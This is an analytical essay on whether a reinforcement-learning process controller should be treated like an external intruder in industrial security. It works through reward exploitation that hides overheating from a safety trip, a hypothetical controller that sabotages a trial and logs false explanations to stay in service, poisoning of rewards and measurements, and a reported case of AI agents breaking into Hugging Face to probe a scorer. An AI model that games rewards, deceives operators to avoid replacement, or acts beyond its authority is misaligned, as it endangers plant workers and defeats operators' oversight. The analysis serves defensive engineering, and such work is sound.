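# How a Learned Process Controller Differs from an External Intruder as a Threat Actor

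## Learned controllers and the intruder that consequence-driven engineering assumes

Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research laboratory, developed consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) to protect power stations, pipelines, chemical works and other industrial plant from sabotage by computer. The laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* assumes that a skilled and determined adversary who targets a critical system can and will get into its network. Since a team using the method cannot count on keeping the adversary out, it works out which physical damage the organisation could not tolerate, then looks for changes to the plant that would stop anyone from causing that damage through a computer.

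The laboratory assumes that the adversary is an intruder, a person or group outside the organisation who breaks into its systems to cause harm. Since 2022, a few plants have had another possible source of damage on their control systems, a learned controller that their owners installed on purpose. A learned controller's rule for turning measurements into commands (its policy) comes from data or trial and error rather than from an engineer. When such a controller misbehaves, nobody has broken in, and its commands reach the valves by the route that the plant's engineers built for them.

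The laboratory wrote its reference documents on CCE with an intruder in mind. It published them in May 2020, about twenty months before a learned controller first ran part of a chemical plant for weeks on end. How well the documents apply to a misbehaving controller depends on how it differs from an intruder in intent, access, time and knowledge of the plant.

### Control loops and safety systems

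A control loop holds some physical quantity near a chosen value, the setpoint. A sensor measures the quantity. The controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, a pump or a heater, which pushes the plant back towards the setpoint, and then the sensor measures again. The usual rule for computing the command is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which, according to the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022), Nicolas Minorsky first proposed in 1922. If $e(t)$ is the gap between setpoint and measurement at time $t$, the command is

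$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

so that the controller responds to the present error, to the error that has piled up, and to how fast the error is changing. An engineer picks the three constants and can read off from them what the controller will do.

Many plants add advanced process control (APC) above the PID loops. APC uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and gives the loops new setpoints in real time. Both layers run on a distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers that operators use to monitor and control the plant. Yokogawa has offered learned controllers for jobs that neither layer does well. For instance, when rain suddenly cools a column, experienced operators often switch off the automatic control and set the valves themselves.

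In a small hypothetical plant, a pump fills a three-metre-tall tank with a process liquid. A baffle divides the tank into two zones, A and B, each with its own heater and thermometer. An opening at the foot of the baffle keeps the level equal on both sides but lets little heat across. Liquid leaves both zones at the same rate and mixes downstream, so the product's temperature is the average of the two. The operators want a level of 2.0 metres and an average temperature of 60 °C. Above 90 °C, the liquid begins to decompose and gives off flammable gas.

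One learned controller runs all of this. Once a second, it reads the level, the two temperatures and the outflow, and sets the speed of the pump and the power of each heater. A controller's authority is the set of plant variables it may change and how far it may change them. This controller's authority consists of those three commands, with the limits on each.

| What the operators want | What the controller may change | What stops it independently |
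|---|---|---|
| Level at 2.0 m | Pump speed, 0 to 100% | Float switch at 2.7 m cuts the pump's power |
| Average temperature at 60 °C | Heater A, 0 to 100%; heater B, 0 to 100% | Trip at an average of 80 °C cuts both heaters |

The right-hand column matters because engineers do not rely on the control loop to handle the worst cases. A safety instrumented system is a second set of sensors, logic and actuators, separate from normal control, that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. This automatic shutdown is called a trip, and an occasion when the plant needs one is called a demand. Engineers keep the system separate so that a fault in the controller does not also disable the trip. Plants also have milder devices such as interlocks, which Yokogawa describes as preventing equipment from starting until certain conditions are met.

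The tank's temperature trip is a small safety instrumented system. It has its own two thermometers, a logic unit that averages their readings, and a contactor (a heavy electrical switch) that cuts both heaters. No cable connects it to the controller's network. Its designers chose the average because the zones normally stay within a few degrees of each other, and using one average causes fewer false trips than using two separate readings. The float switch is simpler and contains no software. Rising liquid lifts it, and it disconnects the pump from the mains whatever speed the controller has set.

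### How training produces a policy

The learned controllers that Yokogawa has put into chemical and gas plants come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error. At each step $t$ the policy $\pi$ takes in the measurements $s_t$ and gives out a command $a_t$. The plant, or a simulation of it, moves on to a new state, and a formula that the designers wrote, the reward function, turns the result into a number $r_t$. The training program then adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total

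$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. After enough rounds the policy scores well, and the engineers may never have told it how to work a valve.

For the tank, a reasonable first attempt at a reward function would be

$$r_t = -\,w_1\,(h_t - 2.0)^2 \;-\; w_2\,(\bar{T}_t - 60)^2 \;-\; w_3\,P_t$$

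with $h_t$ the level in metres, $\bar{T}_t$ the average temperature and $P_t$ the heating power in kilowatts. The weights settle how much a wrong level, a wrong temperature and a kilowatt each cost. They also settle something that is easy to overlook. Suppose $w_2 = 1$, $w_3 = 0.5$, and each extra degree takes 4 kW to hold. Running the tank $x$ degrees too cold then changes the score by $-x^2 + 2x$, which is largest at $x = 1$. A perfectly trained policy would hold the tank at 59 °C for ever, although every operator on site believes that the target is 60. Training aims at the score, and the setpoint matters only as far as it enters the score.

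That example is harmless, and an engineer would catch it in a day, but it shows why the people who build these systems talk so much about rewards. The algorithm behind Yokogawa's controllers partly originated at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. When Yokogawa (2023) announced the first formal adoption of one of these controllers, the institute's Takamitsu Matsubara said that "the key to reinforcement learning is how the reward function is designed". He thought that a reward built closely on process-control knowledge yields a controller that people can rely on all year. By the same reasoning, anything the reward leaves out will be missing from the policy too.

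Training a policy by trial and error on a live distillation column would expose the column to the policy's errors, so engineers usually train it on a simulator or a log of past operation instead. In a simulator, the policy can fail repeatedly without damaging a real plant, but it also learns any mistakes in the simulator's physics. A log records how the real plant behaved, but it covers only what operators actually did, so the value of any command they never tried is a guess. Some designs use both sources and then let the policy keep adjusting itself in service, so the running controller is no longer exactly the one the engineers tested.

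Yokogawa chose the simulator. Its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), dates from 2018. The company tried it in 2019 on a training rig of three connected tanks, to hold the water level in the lowest, and in 2020 on a simulation of an entire chemical plant. Accounts differ slightly on how the later simulators were built. According to Yokogawa's 2022 release, engineers generated the plant model from design information, while *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, in the trade magazine Control Global, describes them building it from actual plant data. Quite possibly they used both. The difference matters because a model based on the design represents the plant as its builders meant it to be, and a ten-year-old plant has usually drifted from that.

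### Advising, moving setpoints, driving actuators

"AI in the control room" covers arrangements that differ greatly in how much harm a bad output can do. A table in Yokogawa's 2022 release sets them out. In the mildest, the software proposes a target value and an operator decides whether to enter it. In the next, the software enters the target value itself, and ordinary PID or APC control works to reach it. In the arrangement Yokogawa calls autonomous control, the software directly sets the manipulated variable, which is the valve opening.

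As an adviser, the tank's controller might suggest 95 °C for zone B, and an operator would reject the suggestion. With authority over setpoints, it could enter 95 °C, but a PID loop would still control the heating, and the DCS could refuse any setpoint above 70 °C. With authority over the heater, it can send 100 per cent power, and only independent protection, if the engineers have installed any, could keep the liquid from overheating. The tank's controller has this last kind of authority, as do the industrial systems most like it.

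An advisory controller can still cause an accident if operators stop checking its proposals, so the boundaries are less clear in practice than on paper. They are still clear enough for the comparison with an intruder, since an intruder in a control network is dangerous largely because he can reach the actuators without going through an operator.

### Learned controllers in live operation

The best documented case is a distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The chemical company JSR owned the plant when the work began in August 2020, and ENEOS Materials has owned it since April 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. To do that well, the plant has to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and the weather often disturbs both. Neither the DCS nor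 APC had managed this, and operators worked two key valves by hand.

FKDPP took over control in steps, first learning a policy on the simulator. Engineers then tested the policy on past operating data, to see what it would have done when problems arose, and on live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were content with its commands. For a time, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated account with interviews from the plant, operators typed the controller's valve settings into the DCS themselves. The controller then drove the two valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and on 30 March 2023 the companies announced formal adoption, which they called the world's first for reinforcement learning that directly controls a plant. The controller remains in routine use. The companies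 report that it uses 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

The AI system controls only two valves on one column. The plant still has its existing interlocks and safety instrumentation, has a prepared response for malfunctions of the AI system, and can stop it and return to ordinary DCS control. A member of the production team recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since grown comfortable with it and say they learn from it. Unusual valve movements are hard to use as a sign of a fault or an attack at Yokkaichi, because they were part of what the company wanted from the system.

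Nearly all the evidence for this record comes from the vendor and a pleased customer, one of whose staff put the controller's reliability at 100 per cent. Even if the controller did run for a year without problems, that would rule out only failure rates above about three a year at 95 per cent confidence, assuming failures occur at random at a constant rate. This is reassuring about everyday control but provides almost no evidence about the rare event that would destroy a column. The announcements also omit the reward function and the limits on valve travel. Staff say that the model works within 5 per cent of the target level and that they would like 2 per cent, but they do not make clear whether 5 per cent is an imposed limit or a result that the controller achieves.

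It is also not entirely clear when the policy changed. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later account, a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two may refer to different occasions. But operators need to know which controller they are running to judge whether it has gone wrong, and a reader can't determine that from the public record.

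The second case is larger. On 29 October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several FKDPP controllers were working together to run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This stage uses an amine solvent to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw gas, then regenerates the solvent with steam. The controllers act directly on the process. After simulator training and a separate evaluation, engineers introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the unit. As at Yokkaichi, the controllers run inside Yokogawa's own control system so that the plant's existing safety functions still apply. Early results are a 10 to 15 per cent cut in amine and steam use, a cut of about 5 per cent in power use, and far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa says the detailed evaluation is still in progress.

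At Fadhili, unlike at Yokkaichi, several learned controllers act on one process at the same time, and a fault in how they coordinate may not be visible in any one of them. The release does not name the valves or pumps they command, so the extent of their authority is hard to judge. Learned controllers are also used outside the chemical industry, and the best-known example is Google's data-centre cooling.

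### What the agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning programmable systems that act on the physical world. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate published it on 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

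The most relevant advice for learned controllers from CISA and its partners is to limit active control where no human is in the loop, both for safety and because AI systems may not keep up with the timing a process demands. The agencies urge caution with any system that directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation, log the system's decisions under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine, and watch for drift, the loss of accuracy when the process moves away from the training data. In their view, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

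By the standard of this guidance, Yokkaichi does well on the fallback but less well on keeping a human in the loop. Yokogawa reported that people only needed to monitor during the 35-day test and that basically no intervention was required. This is not a charge of non-compliance, since neither Japan nor Saudi Arabia took part in the guidance and the column had been running for almost four years when it was published. But the case does show that industry has already gone further than nine security agencies are comfortable with.

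Part of the advice from CISA and its partners fits a learned controller poorly. They prefer designs that push data out of the plant network to the AI system and give the system no persistent access back in. This works for their example of a program that predicts generator failures, but not for a controller, whose whole function is to send commands into the plant. Their table of AI uses by network level runs from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. The nearest entry to a learned controller is a small pre-trained model on a local controller that detects anomalies, balances loads or helps maintain a safe state.

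The agencies also list ten kinds of risk. Outsiders may manipulate the AI system, for example through its data or its prompts. The system may fail without interference because the data are poor or the process has changed, and its operators may come to rely on it too much. None of the ten involves the system working against its operators on its own initiative. CCE does assume an adversary who deliberately works against the operators.

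### The intruder in CCE

*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) and the companion documents on the later phases describe CCE's four phases as follows.

1. Consequence prioritisation: the team decides which events the organisation could not tolerate.
2. System-of-systems analysis: it gathers everything that an adversary would need to know about the systems behind those events.
3. Consequence-based targeting: it works out, from the adversary's side, how he would bring each event about.
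4. Mitigations and protections: it removes the possibility, or failing that makes the attack easier to detect and to recover from.

Phase 1 begins with three baseline assumptions about the adversary. He has logical and physical access, with all credentials and a way into the control system. He understands the critical equipment and processes well enough to affect them. He also has the equipment, tools and engineering expertise he needs.

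On that footing the team lists events. It draws on past human error, engineering failures and natural disasters as well as on known attacks, so as not to miss a subtle form of sabotage, and strikes out any event that nobody could cause by cyber means. It then scores what is left. In the laboratory's example for an electricity company there are six criteria, each with a value of 0, 1, 3 or 5, and the weighted sum is

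$$3A + 3D + 3B + 2I + 2S + C$$

where $A$ is the area affected, $D$ the duration, $B$ the breadth of the attack, $I$ the owner's confidence in the integrity of the system afterwards, $S$ safety and $C$ cost. The maximum is 70. The events with the highest scores become high-consequence events: physical events, achievable by cyber means, that the organisation cannot tolerate.

Freeman and colleagues demonstrate the sum on a failure during the commissioning of a power plant. An interruption of supply disabled the control system. Neither the pump that should have oiled a steam turbine's bearings nor the emergency pump started, and the turbine coasted to a stop without oil. Repairs cost 12 million dollars, and lost income came to 30 million. The team's values give $3(1) + 3(5) + 3(3) + 2(3) + 2(1) + 3 = 38$, or 54 per cent of the maximum. Freeman and colleagues point out that there was no attacker,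 but the score can still be calculated because the formula has no term for who caused the damage or why.

Phase 1 assesses the impact of an event and explicitly leaves aside aspects of likelihood, including intent. This makes the contrast between a hostile intruder and a learned controller much narrower in Phase 1, where the intruder is assumed to be inside already with every password, and his hostility does not affect the score. A team listing events for the heated tank would include an overfill and an overheating whether it had an intruder or the controller in mind, and would rank them in the same order. If anything, the Phase 1 intruder has more access than the controller, since he can reach the whole plant and the controller operates only a pump and two heaters.

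The differences appear in the next two phases, where the team takes back much of what it granted the adversary. Freeman and colleagues describe real adversaries as starting with large gaps in their knowledge. Only the organisation knows in detail how its process works, who does what and which suppliers are involved. They call this insider's advantage "perfect knowledge". In Phase 2, the team tries to assemble this knowledge for each high-consequence event, and has to guard the resulting file closely because an adversary could use it to plan an attack.

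Phase 3 then turns the file into attack scenarios. For every element that the adversary would have to manipulate, the team fills in four fields:

- Access: the steps by which he reaches the target, whether through a network, a person or a supplier.
- Actions: what has to happen at the target for the event to occur.
- Timing: the order and speed of those actions, including any delay that serves to avoid detection or to increase the damage.
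- Triggering: what sets the actions off, which may be the adversary himself in real time, or a condition that he defined beforehand.

The intruder also has critical needs, which are the information, equipment or software he must acquire before the attack can work. To damage a physical process, he needs to know in detail how it behaves, and he may have to buy the same equipment to find out. Each scenario has many possible routes, and the team looks for the choke points where they meet.

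Identifying critical needs also helps defenders catch an adversary as he tries to obtain them. The team records each need, where it is kept and who can see it, and can then set tripwires, which are checks that reveal an intruder when he tries to obtain it. This approach assumes that an outsider gradually collects what he lacks, probably over a long campaign. A controller that the owner trained on a model of the plant and connected to the pump doesn't need to collect anything before it can act on that pump, so several of these fields need different answers when the controller is the actor.

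Phase 4 distinguishes protections, which make the event impossible by cyber means, from mitigations, which leave it possible but help the organisation to detect, respond or recover. The laboratory's example of a protection involves a storage tank filled by a pump that a programmable controller governs. Overfilling the tank would be a high-consequence event, so the laboratory proposes a separate float switch that physically disconnects the pump from its supply. With the switch in place, an adversary who controlled every computer on the site still could not overfill the tank by cyber means alone.

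Mitigations are for cases where no such device exists, or where it would cost too much or get in the way. Freeman and colleagues cite the attacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2015. Months earlier, one power company there had found an adversary in its corporate network and taken action, which did not remove him but may have hindered him enough to spare the company. None of the companies that lost power had noticed anything beforehand. Freeman and colleagues use detection to mean not only watching a network but also noticing that a critical component has failed to arrive or that a critical system is behaving in an unexplained way. Unexplained behaviour would be a warning sign in a learned controller too, but only if someone could tell which of its behaviour was explained.

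When money is short, the team has to rank the options. Protections come ahead of mitigations. Freeman and colleagues then suggest weighing how difficult each attack would be and whether anyone has already carried out something similar, reasoning that an adversary will try the easy and familiar route before the hard one. The ranking therefore depends again on an assumption about the actor, namely that it chooses between routes based on the effort each would take.

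The heated tank's float switch is taken from the laboratory's example and fully protects against an overfill. It has no network address, and no control policy, whatever its origin, can run the pump once the switch has cut the power. The temperature trip is nearly as independent, since neither an intruder on the control network nor the controller can send it a message. However, it responds only to the average temperature of zones A and B, cutting the heaters when that average reaches 80 °C, whereas the liquid in either zone begins to decompose when that zone reaches 90 °C.

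## Intent and targeting: when a controller counts as a threat actor

A heater at full power warms zone B at the same rate regardless of who or what sent the command. Defenders still use security vocabularies that classify the sender, because they treat an intruder differently from a broken relay. A learned controller does not fit neatly into these categories.

### Threat actors and threat sources

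STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), maintained by the standards body OASIS, is a common format for sharing records about cyberattacks. *STIX v2.1* (2025) defines threat actors as individuals, groups or organisations "believed to be operating with malicious intent". Analysts must name the actor, but they can leave the fields for goals, motivation, skill and resources blank. They also don't have to prove malicious intent. The older *STIX v1.2.1* described the record as covering an actor's "presumed intent and historically observed behavior", so analysts may infer intent from the pattern of attacks.

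A learned controller cannot be a threat actor in this sense because it is neither a person nor an organisation. It could be listed in the same record as a "tool", OASIS's term for legitimate software that threat actors use in attacks. But a tool has a user, and when a controller overheats the tank by itself, nobody is using it for that purpose.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works with the broader idea of a threat source. According to NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a threat source is either an intent and a method aimed at exploiting a vulnerability, or a situation and a method that may exploit one by accident. NIST distinguishes four types:

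- Adversarial: hostile cyber or physical attacks.
- Accidental: human errors, whether someone does the wrong thing or fails to do the right one.
- Structural: failures of hardware, software or environmental controls that the organisation runs itself.
- Environmental: disasters, accidents and failures beyond the organisation's control.

The type of threat source determines what an assessor rates. NIST has assessors rate adversarial sources on capability, intent and targeting. Targeting is roughly how specifically the adversary has singled out the victim. An assessor who classifies a source as a software failure therefore has no reason to ask what it targets.

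NIST also defines a threat as something that does harm through an information system by unauthorised access, by destroying, disclosing or modifying information, or by denying service. The controller's access to heater B is authorised, and a command for full power leaves the site's files intact. On a strict reading, the controller could wreck the tank without a threat having occurred. NIST presumably did not intend this, since it lists software failure as a threat source, but the wording fits an intruder much better than a controller.

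### Mistaken, reward-exploiting and deliberately misaligned controllers

Engineers who say that a learned controller has misbehaved can mean three quite different things, and each of them sits differently in NIST's scheme.

A mistaken controller acts wrongly because its data or its situation differ from those in its training. Suppose the thermometer in zone A fails during a morning warm-up and keeps reporting 30 °C, a fault that the training simulator never included. The controller heats both zones alike until its two readings average 60 °C. With one reading stuck at 30 °C, the average would reach 60 °C only when both zones were at 90 °C, because (30 + 90)/2 = 60. The trip, which has its own thermometers, acts before then. NIST's structural type fits this case well enough, because a component failed and the software did not handle the failure properly.

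A reward-exploiting controller scores well on its stated objective in a way that its designers did not want. The tank's reward counts the level, the average temperature and the total heating power. Suppose that zone A has slightly poorer insulation than zone B, and that the feed and the surrounding air are both at 25 °C. In steady operation, the heaters then draw, in kilowatts,

$$P = 2.1\,(T_A - 25) + 1.9\,(T_B - 25)$$

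With both zones at 60 °C, this comes to 140 kW. But a policy can get the same average with heater A off, zone A at 25 °C and zone B at 95 °C, which lowers the power to 133 kW. This assumes the engineers have raised $w_2$ enough to correct the one-degree shortfall described earlier. The score goes up and the average used by the trip stays at 60 °C, but the liquid in zone B decomposes. The designers never wrote into the reward that the zones should be at similar temperatures, because in ordinary operation they always had been.

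The structural type fits poorly because no part has failed here. An assessor might instead call the source accidental, because an engineer made an error in writing the reward. That assigns responsibility reasonably but gives little idea of what to expect from the controller, whose behaviour will be far more regular than human error usually is.

A deliberately misaligned controller plans towards a goal that its operators did not set, and chooses harm or concealment as a means. For example, a much more elaborate controller for the tank might also receive the maintenance schedule and the operators' messages, and might have acquired in training the goal of staying in service. If the schedule showed that the operators were going to try ordinary PID control for a week, the controller could let zone B climb to 88 °C just before the handover and log an innocent explanation, so that the PID loops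 would start from a state they handle badly and the operators would abandon the trial.

The tank's actual controller could not do this, because none of its four measurements contains information about a trial. Nothing in Yokogawa's accounts suggests that the controllers at Yokkaichi or Fadhili receive such information either. If a controller of the elaborate kind existed, it would fit NIST's adversarial type, because it would have capability, intent and targeting in the ordinary sense of those words. It would fall outside OASIS's definition only because it is not a person.

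### The controller as an intruder's instrument

An intruder can also do damage through a controller that is working properly, by feeding it false information. The process-automation consultant Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, describes how such a controller could look normal while a series of small, individually plausible changes uses up the plant's safety margin. From the control room, this may be hard to distinguish from a controller making a mistake, but the intruder is acting with a purpose, and the controller is the intruder's tool in OASIS's sense.

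Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, worked out what an intruder can achieve by falsifying only the reward. They studied linear quadratic control, a standard setting in which the plant's next state depends linearly on its present state $x_t$ and the command $u_t$. The learner tries to minimise a quadratic cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

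$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + \text{noise}, \qquad c_t = x_t^{\top} D x_t + d^{\top} x_t + r + u_t^{\top} E u_t$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the plant, the weights $D$, $E$ and $d$ describe what the designers care about, and $r$ is a constant. The tank's reward has nearly this form. For a given plant and weights, exactly one policy of the form $u_t = Kx_t + k$ gives the lowest expected cost over time, so whoever sets the weights also determines the policy.

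The attacker in this model alters only the cost figures that reach the learner, leaving the plant, the measurements and the commands untouched. The learner still works correctly. In one version, it estimates the plant and the weights from a record of 400 time steps, then computes the best policy for those estimates. In the other, it improves its policy while it runs. Huang and Zhu tried both on a simulated vehicle that should come to rest at the origin. Both learned to bring the vehicle to rest at a different point, which the attacker had picked because it was dangerous.

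For the learner trained on recorded data, the false costs differed from the true ones by only 2.296 per cent overall. They left its feedback gains $K$ unchanged and shifted only the constant $k$, so the vehicle handled as well as before but stopped in the wrong place. A tank controller that an intruder had corrupted in this way might hold a wrong temperature of 75 °C very steadily, but operators would still see 75 °C on the thermometers.

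Huang and Zhu also proved that a small falsification can cause only a limited change in the policy. For the gains,

$$\|K^{\dagger} - K^{*}\| \;\le\; c_1\,\|D^{\dagger} - D^{*}\| + c_2\,\|E^{\dagger} - E^{*}\|$$

where stars mark the true values, daggers mark the falsified ones, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the plant and the true weights. They showed that finding the smallest falsification for a given target policy is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a standard solver will find the best answer if there is one. They also gave exact conditions for whether there is one. Some policies are out of reach however much the attacker falsifies. In particular, he cannot teach this learner a policy that makes the plant unstable, because no cost of the permitted form makes such a policy the cheapest.

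They take the bound to mean that the policy is somewhat robust to unintended changes in the cost. An engineer who gets a weight slightly wrong should get a slightly wrong policy, as when the tank settled at 59 °C. The same bound applies to the attacker, but he chooses the direction of the error, and in the simulation an error of 2.3 per cent was enough for him. An accidental error of that size would point towards the dangerous spot only by chance. Intent therefore changes what an error of a given size is likely to do.

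How far the result applies to a real plant depends on where the cost figures come from. Huang and Zhu consider systems whose costs come from users' feedback or travel over a network from the plant to a remote learner. The tank's controller computes its reward from its own measurements, so an intruder would have to alter the formula or the training log. Neither change would affect a fixed policy if made after training.

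An attacker can also tamper with measurements. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, King, Do and Chen (2023) altered the recorded states in a training log but left the costs and commands unchanged. The learner then estimated the wrong plant and computed a policy that was right for that estimate. In their first simulated example, the resulting policy came very close to the attacker's target. However, the estimated plant differed greatly from the true one, with one coefficient going from 0.11 to 2.57, and an engineer who compared the estimate with design data might well notice. King and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows exactly how the learner works.

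An intruder may not need to tamper with a controller's training. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, trained controllers for simulated power grids, left them intact, and changed the measurements they received. In a voltage-control task, changing the demand and renewable generation figures by no more than 5 per cent pushed the grid well outside its safe range. The attacker had no model of the grid or the controller, but could observe the controller's inputs and query it for its response.

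Chen and colleagues remark that one can also regard this attacker as the worst case of measurement noise. In the tank example, an intruder who made zone A's thermometer report 30 °C would cause exactly the same heating as the thermometer that failed on its own. The only difference would be the source of the false reading, which determines whether the controller acted in error or served as the intruder's instrument.

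### Harm that falls in the same place every time

Someone who doubts that controllers belong among adversaries can argue that targeting something means choosing it as a victim, which a policy with no model of harm cannot do. On this view, any harm the policy does is untargeted, and a defender should think about it the same way as equipment failure.

The claim about choice holds for the tank's controller. Its reward has no term for decomposition, and it takes in no information about gas, fire or the people nearby. But the conclusion would mislead a defender, who would expect heater faults to occur in zone A about as often as in zone B over the years. The reward-exploiting controller overheats zone B every time, because 1.9 is less than 2.1. If engineers trained it a hundred times from different starting points, and the training worked, all hundred policies would hold zone B at 95 °C.

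Corrosion and wear also tend to make equipment fail at its weakest point, but training adds a selection effect that they lack. If the simulator includes the trip, each trip during training cuts the heating and lowers the policy's score, so the policy learns to avoid states that cause trips. Any harmful state it settles in is therefore likely to be one the trip doesn't detect. If zone B overheated undetected because the trip measures only the average, it would look like the work of someone who had studied the plant, at least to a defender who knew nothing about the reward.

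Targeting also probably doesn't require a choice, at least as security analysts use the word. OASIS's format lets an analyst record that a threat actor targets a vulnerability, and its example is an attacker whose attacks "often exploit that Vulnerability". This describes a frequency, and the reward-exploiting controller easily fits the description because it often exploits a vulnerability, the trip's reliance on an average.

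A defender needs to know where to expect harm from a controller, even if one reasonably reserves the word "targeting" for chosen victims. NIST asks about intent and targeting because the answers narrow down the events worth considering. For a reward-exploiting controller, the reward and the physics of the plant can also narrow them down, and the owner has the reward in writing, unlike an intruder's aims.

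Adversaries also change their plans to get round safeguards they notice, perhaps by delaying an attack, which NIST calls threat shifting. Something similar happens when engineers retrain a reward-exploiting controller. If they add a heavy penalty for any zone above 85 °C, the new policy will hold zone B at 85 °C and zone A at 35 °C, which still saves 5 of the original 7 kW and leaves zone B five degrees from decomposition. But a fixed policy doesn't change until the next training run, whereas an intruder may change plans the same afternoon.

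Some AI systems do choose their victims. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work, rather than by stealing the answers. Agents joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They chose Hugging Face in any ordinary sense, but as a means to a better score, and the finding gives no reason to think that they wanted to harm the company for its own sake.

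In the terms used for the tank, this was reward exploitation, but it involved the kind of planning that defines a deliberately misaligned system, so the two categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. The case is also hard to fit to OASIS's definition. Defenders at Hugging Face who saw only the intrusion would have had good reason to believe the intent was malicious and to open a threat actor record, even though the attack had grown out of the agents' own projects.

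These agents were language models, so the case is poor evidence about what a process controller would do. But it does show what an inquiry into motive needs. METR could examine the agents' written reasoning and messages, though there was so much material that its investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The tank's controller leaves no written reasoning, so an investigator would have to use the reward, the policy and a record of heater powers to work out why zone B was hot.

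### How much the actor matters

Koelemij thinks process safety can mostly do without such questions. He writes that in a high-hazard process, "the initiating actor is rarely the most important question". An operator, a software defect, a compromised optimiser or an autonomous AI system may start a runaway reaction, and it can escalate in the same way whichever of them started it. He would rather ask whether anything can push the process outside its safe operating limits, and whether independent protection would then be sufficient. For the same reason, he cares more about authority than capability. In his view, an AI system may be dangerous if it can influence a reactor, but not merely because it understands how the reactor works.

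This agrees with the first phase of CCE, which scores an event without regard to intent. NIST also accepts that one event can have many sources. Its example is a server that goes offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Koelemij is clearly right for the designer of the tank's trip, since 95 °C in zone B is too hot whatever caused it.

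He makes an exception for manipulation, which involves an actor with intent. He argues that engineers should also ask whether someone could deliberately induce an AI system to make unsafe decisions while it appears to operate correctly, and he calls this question critical.

The actor also matters for the work that remains once the protection is in place, or before anyone has found the gap in it. NIST treats risk as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is, and likelihood depends heavily on the source. So do the signs that would give the problem away and the right thing to do about it. For the heated tank, the differences are roughly these:

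| Source of the overheating | Likelihood | What could reveal it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken controller with a stuck thermometer | Engineers can estimate it from failure records | A different reading at the trip's own thermometers | Replace the thermometer and add the fault to the simulator |
| Reward-exploiting controller | Close to certain in steady operation | Zone temperatures 70 degrees apart on the operators' screens | Take the policy out of service and correct the reward |
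| Deliberately misaligned controller | No track record to estimate it from | Evidence from outside the controller, since its log may be false | Withdraw its authority and distrust its records |
| Intruder who falsifies the readings | Depends on his decision | A different reading at the trip's own thermometers, and perhaps traces on the network | Shut him out, keep the evidence and check any data he could have altered |

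If engineers see a false reading of 30 °C and assume the thermometer is broken, they will replace it, and an intruder who falsified the reading will still be on the network. A security team can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If it finds zone B at 95 °C and the trip has not acted, it may reasonably suspect sabotage. It could search the network for weeks without finding anyone, then restore the controller from a clean backup. The backup contains the same policy, so zone B will heat up again.

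## Access: what the controller holds from the start and what it lacks

The learned controller has been sending commands to heater B since engineers installed it. If it overheats zone B, a security team that searches the network will find no intruder, because the controller didn't have to break in. An intruder who wanted the same result would have to break into the company's computers, find the ones that run the tank and work out how they command heater B, and he might leave traces at every step.

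### What an intruder must do first

An attack on an industrial plant takes a lot of preparation. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, divide it into two stages. In Stage 1, which resembles espionage, the intruder researches the target, prepares his tools, breaks into a first computer, sets up a way to control it from outside, and explores the network for information about the plant. In Stage 2, he uses that information to develop an attack on this particular plant, tests it on similar equipment, delivers it and sets it off. He needs this stage because each control system reflects the process it runs and the choices of its engineers, so an untested attack is unlikely to have the physical effect he wants.

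Assante and Lee think the length of this chain helps defenders, since each stage is another chance to notice the intruder, but the tank's controller does not go through most of these stages.

| What an intruder has to do | What defenders may notice | The tank's learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Research the plant and its staff | Odd queries in the logs of the company's websites | Engineers gave it a simulator of the plant |
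| Break into a first computer | A malicious email, or a stolen password in use | Engineers installed it |
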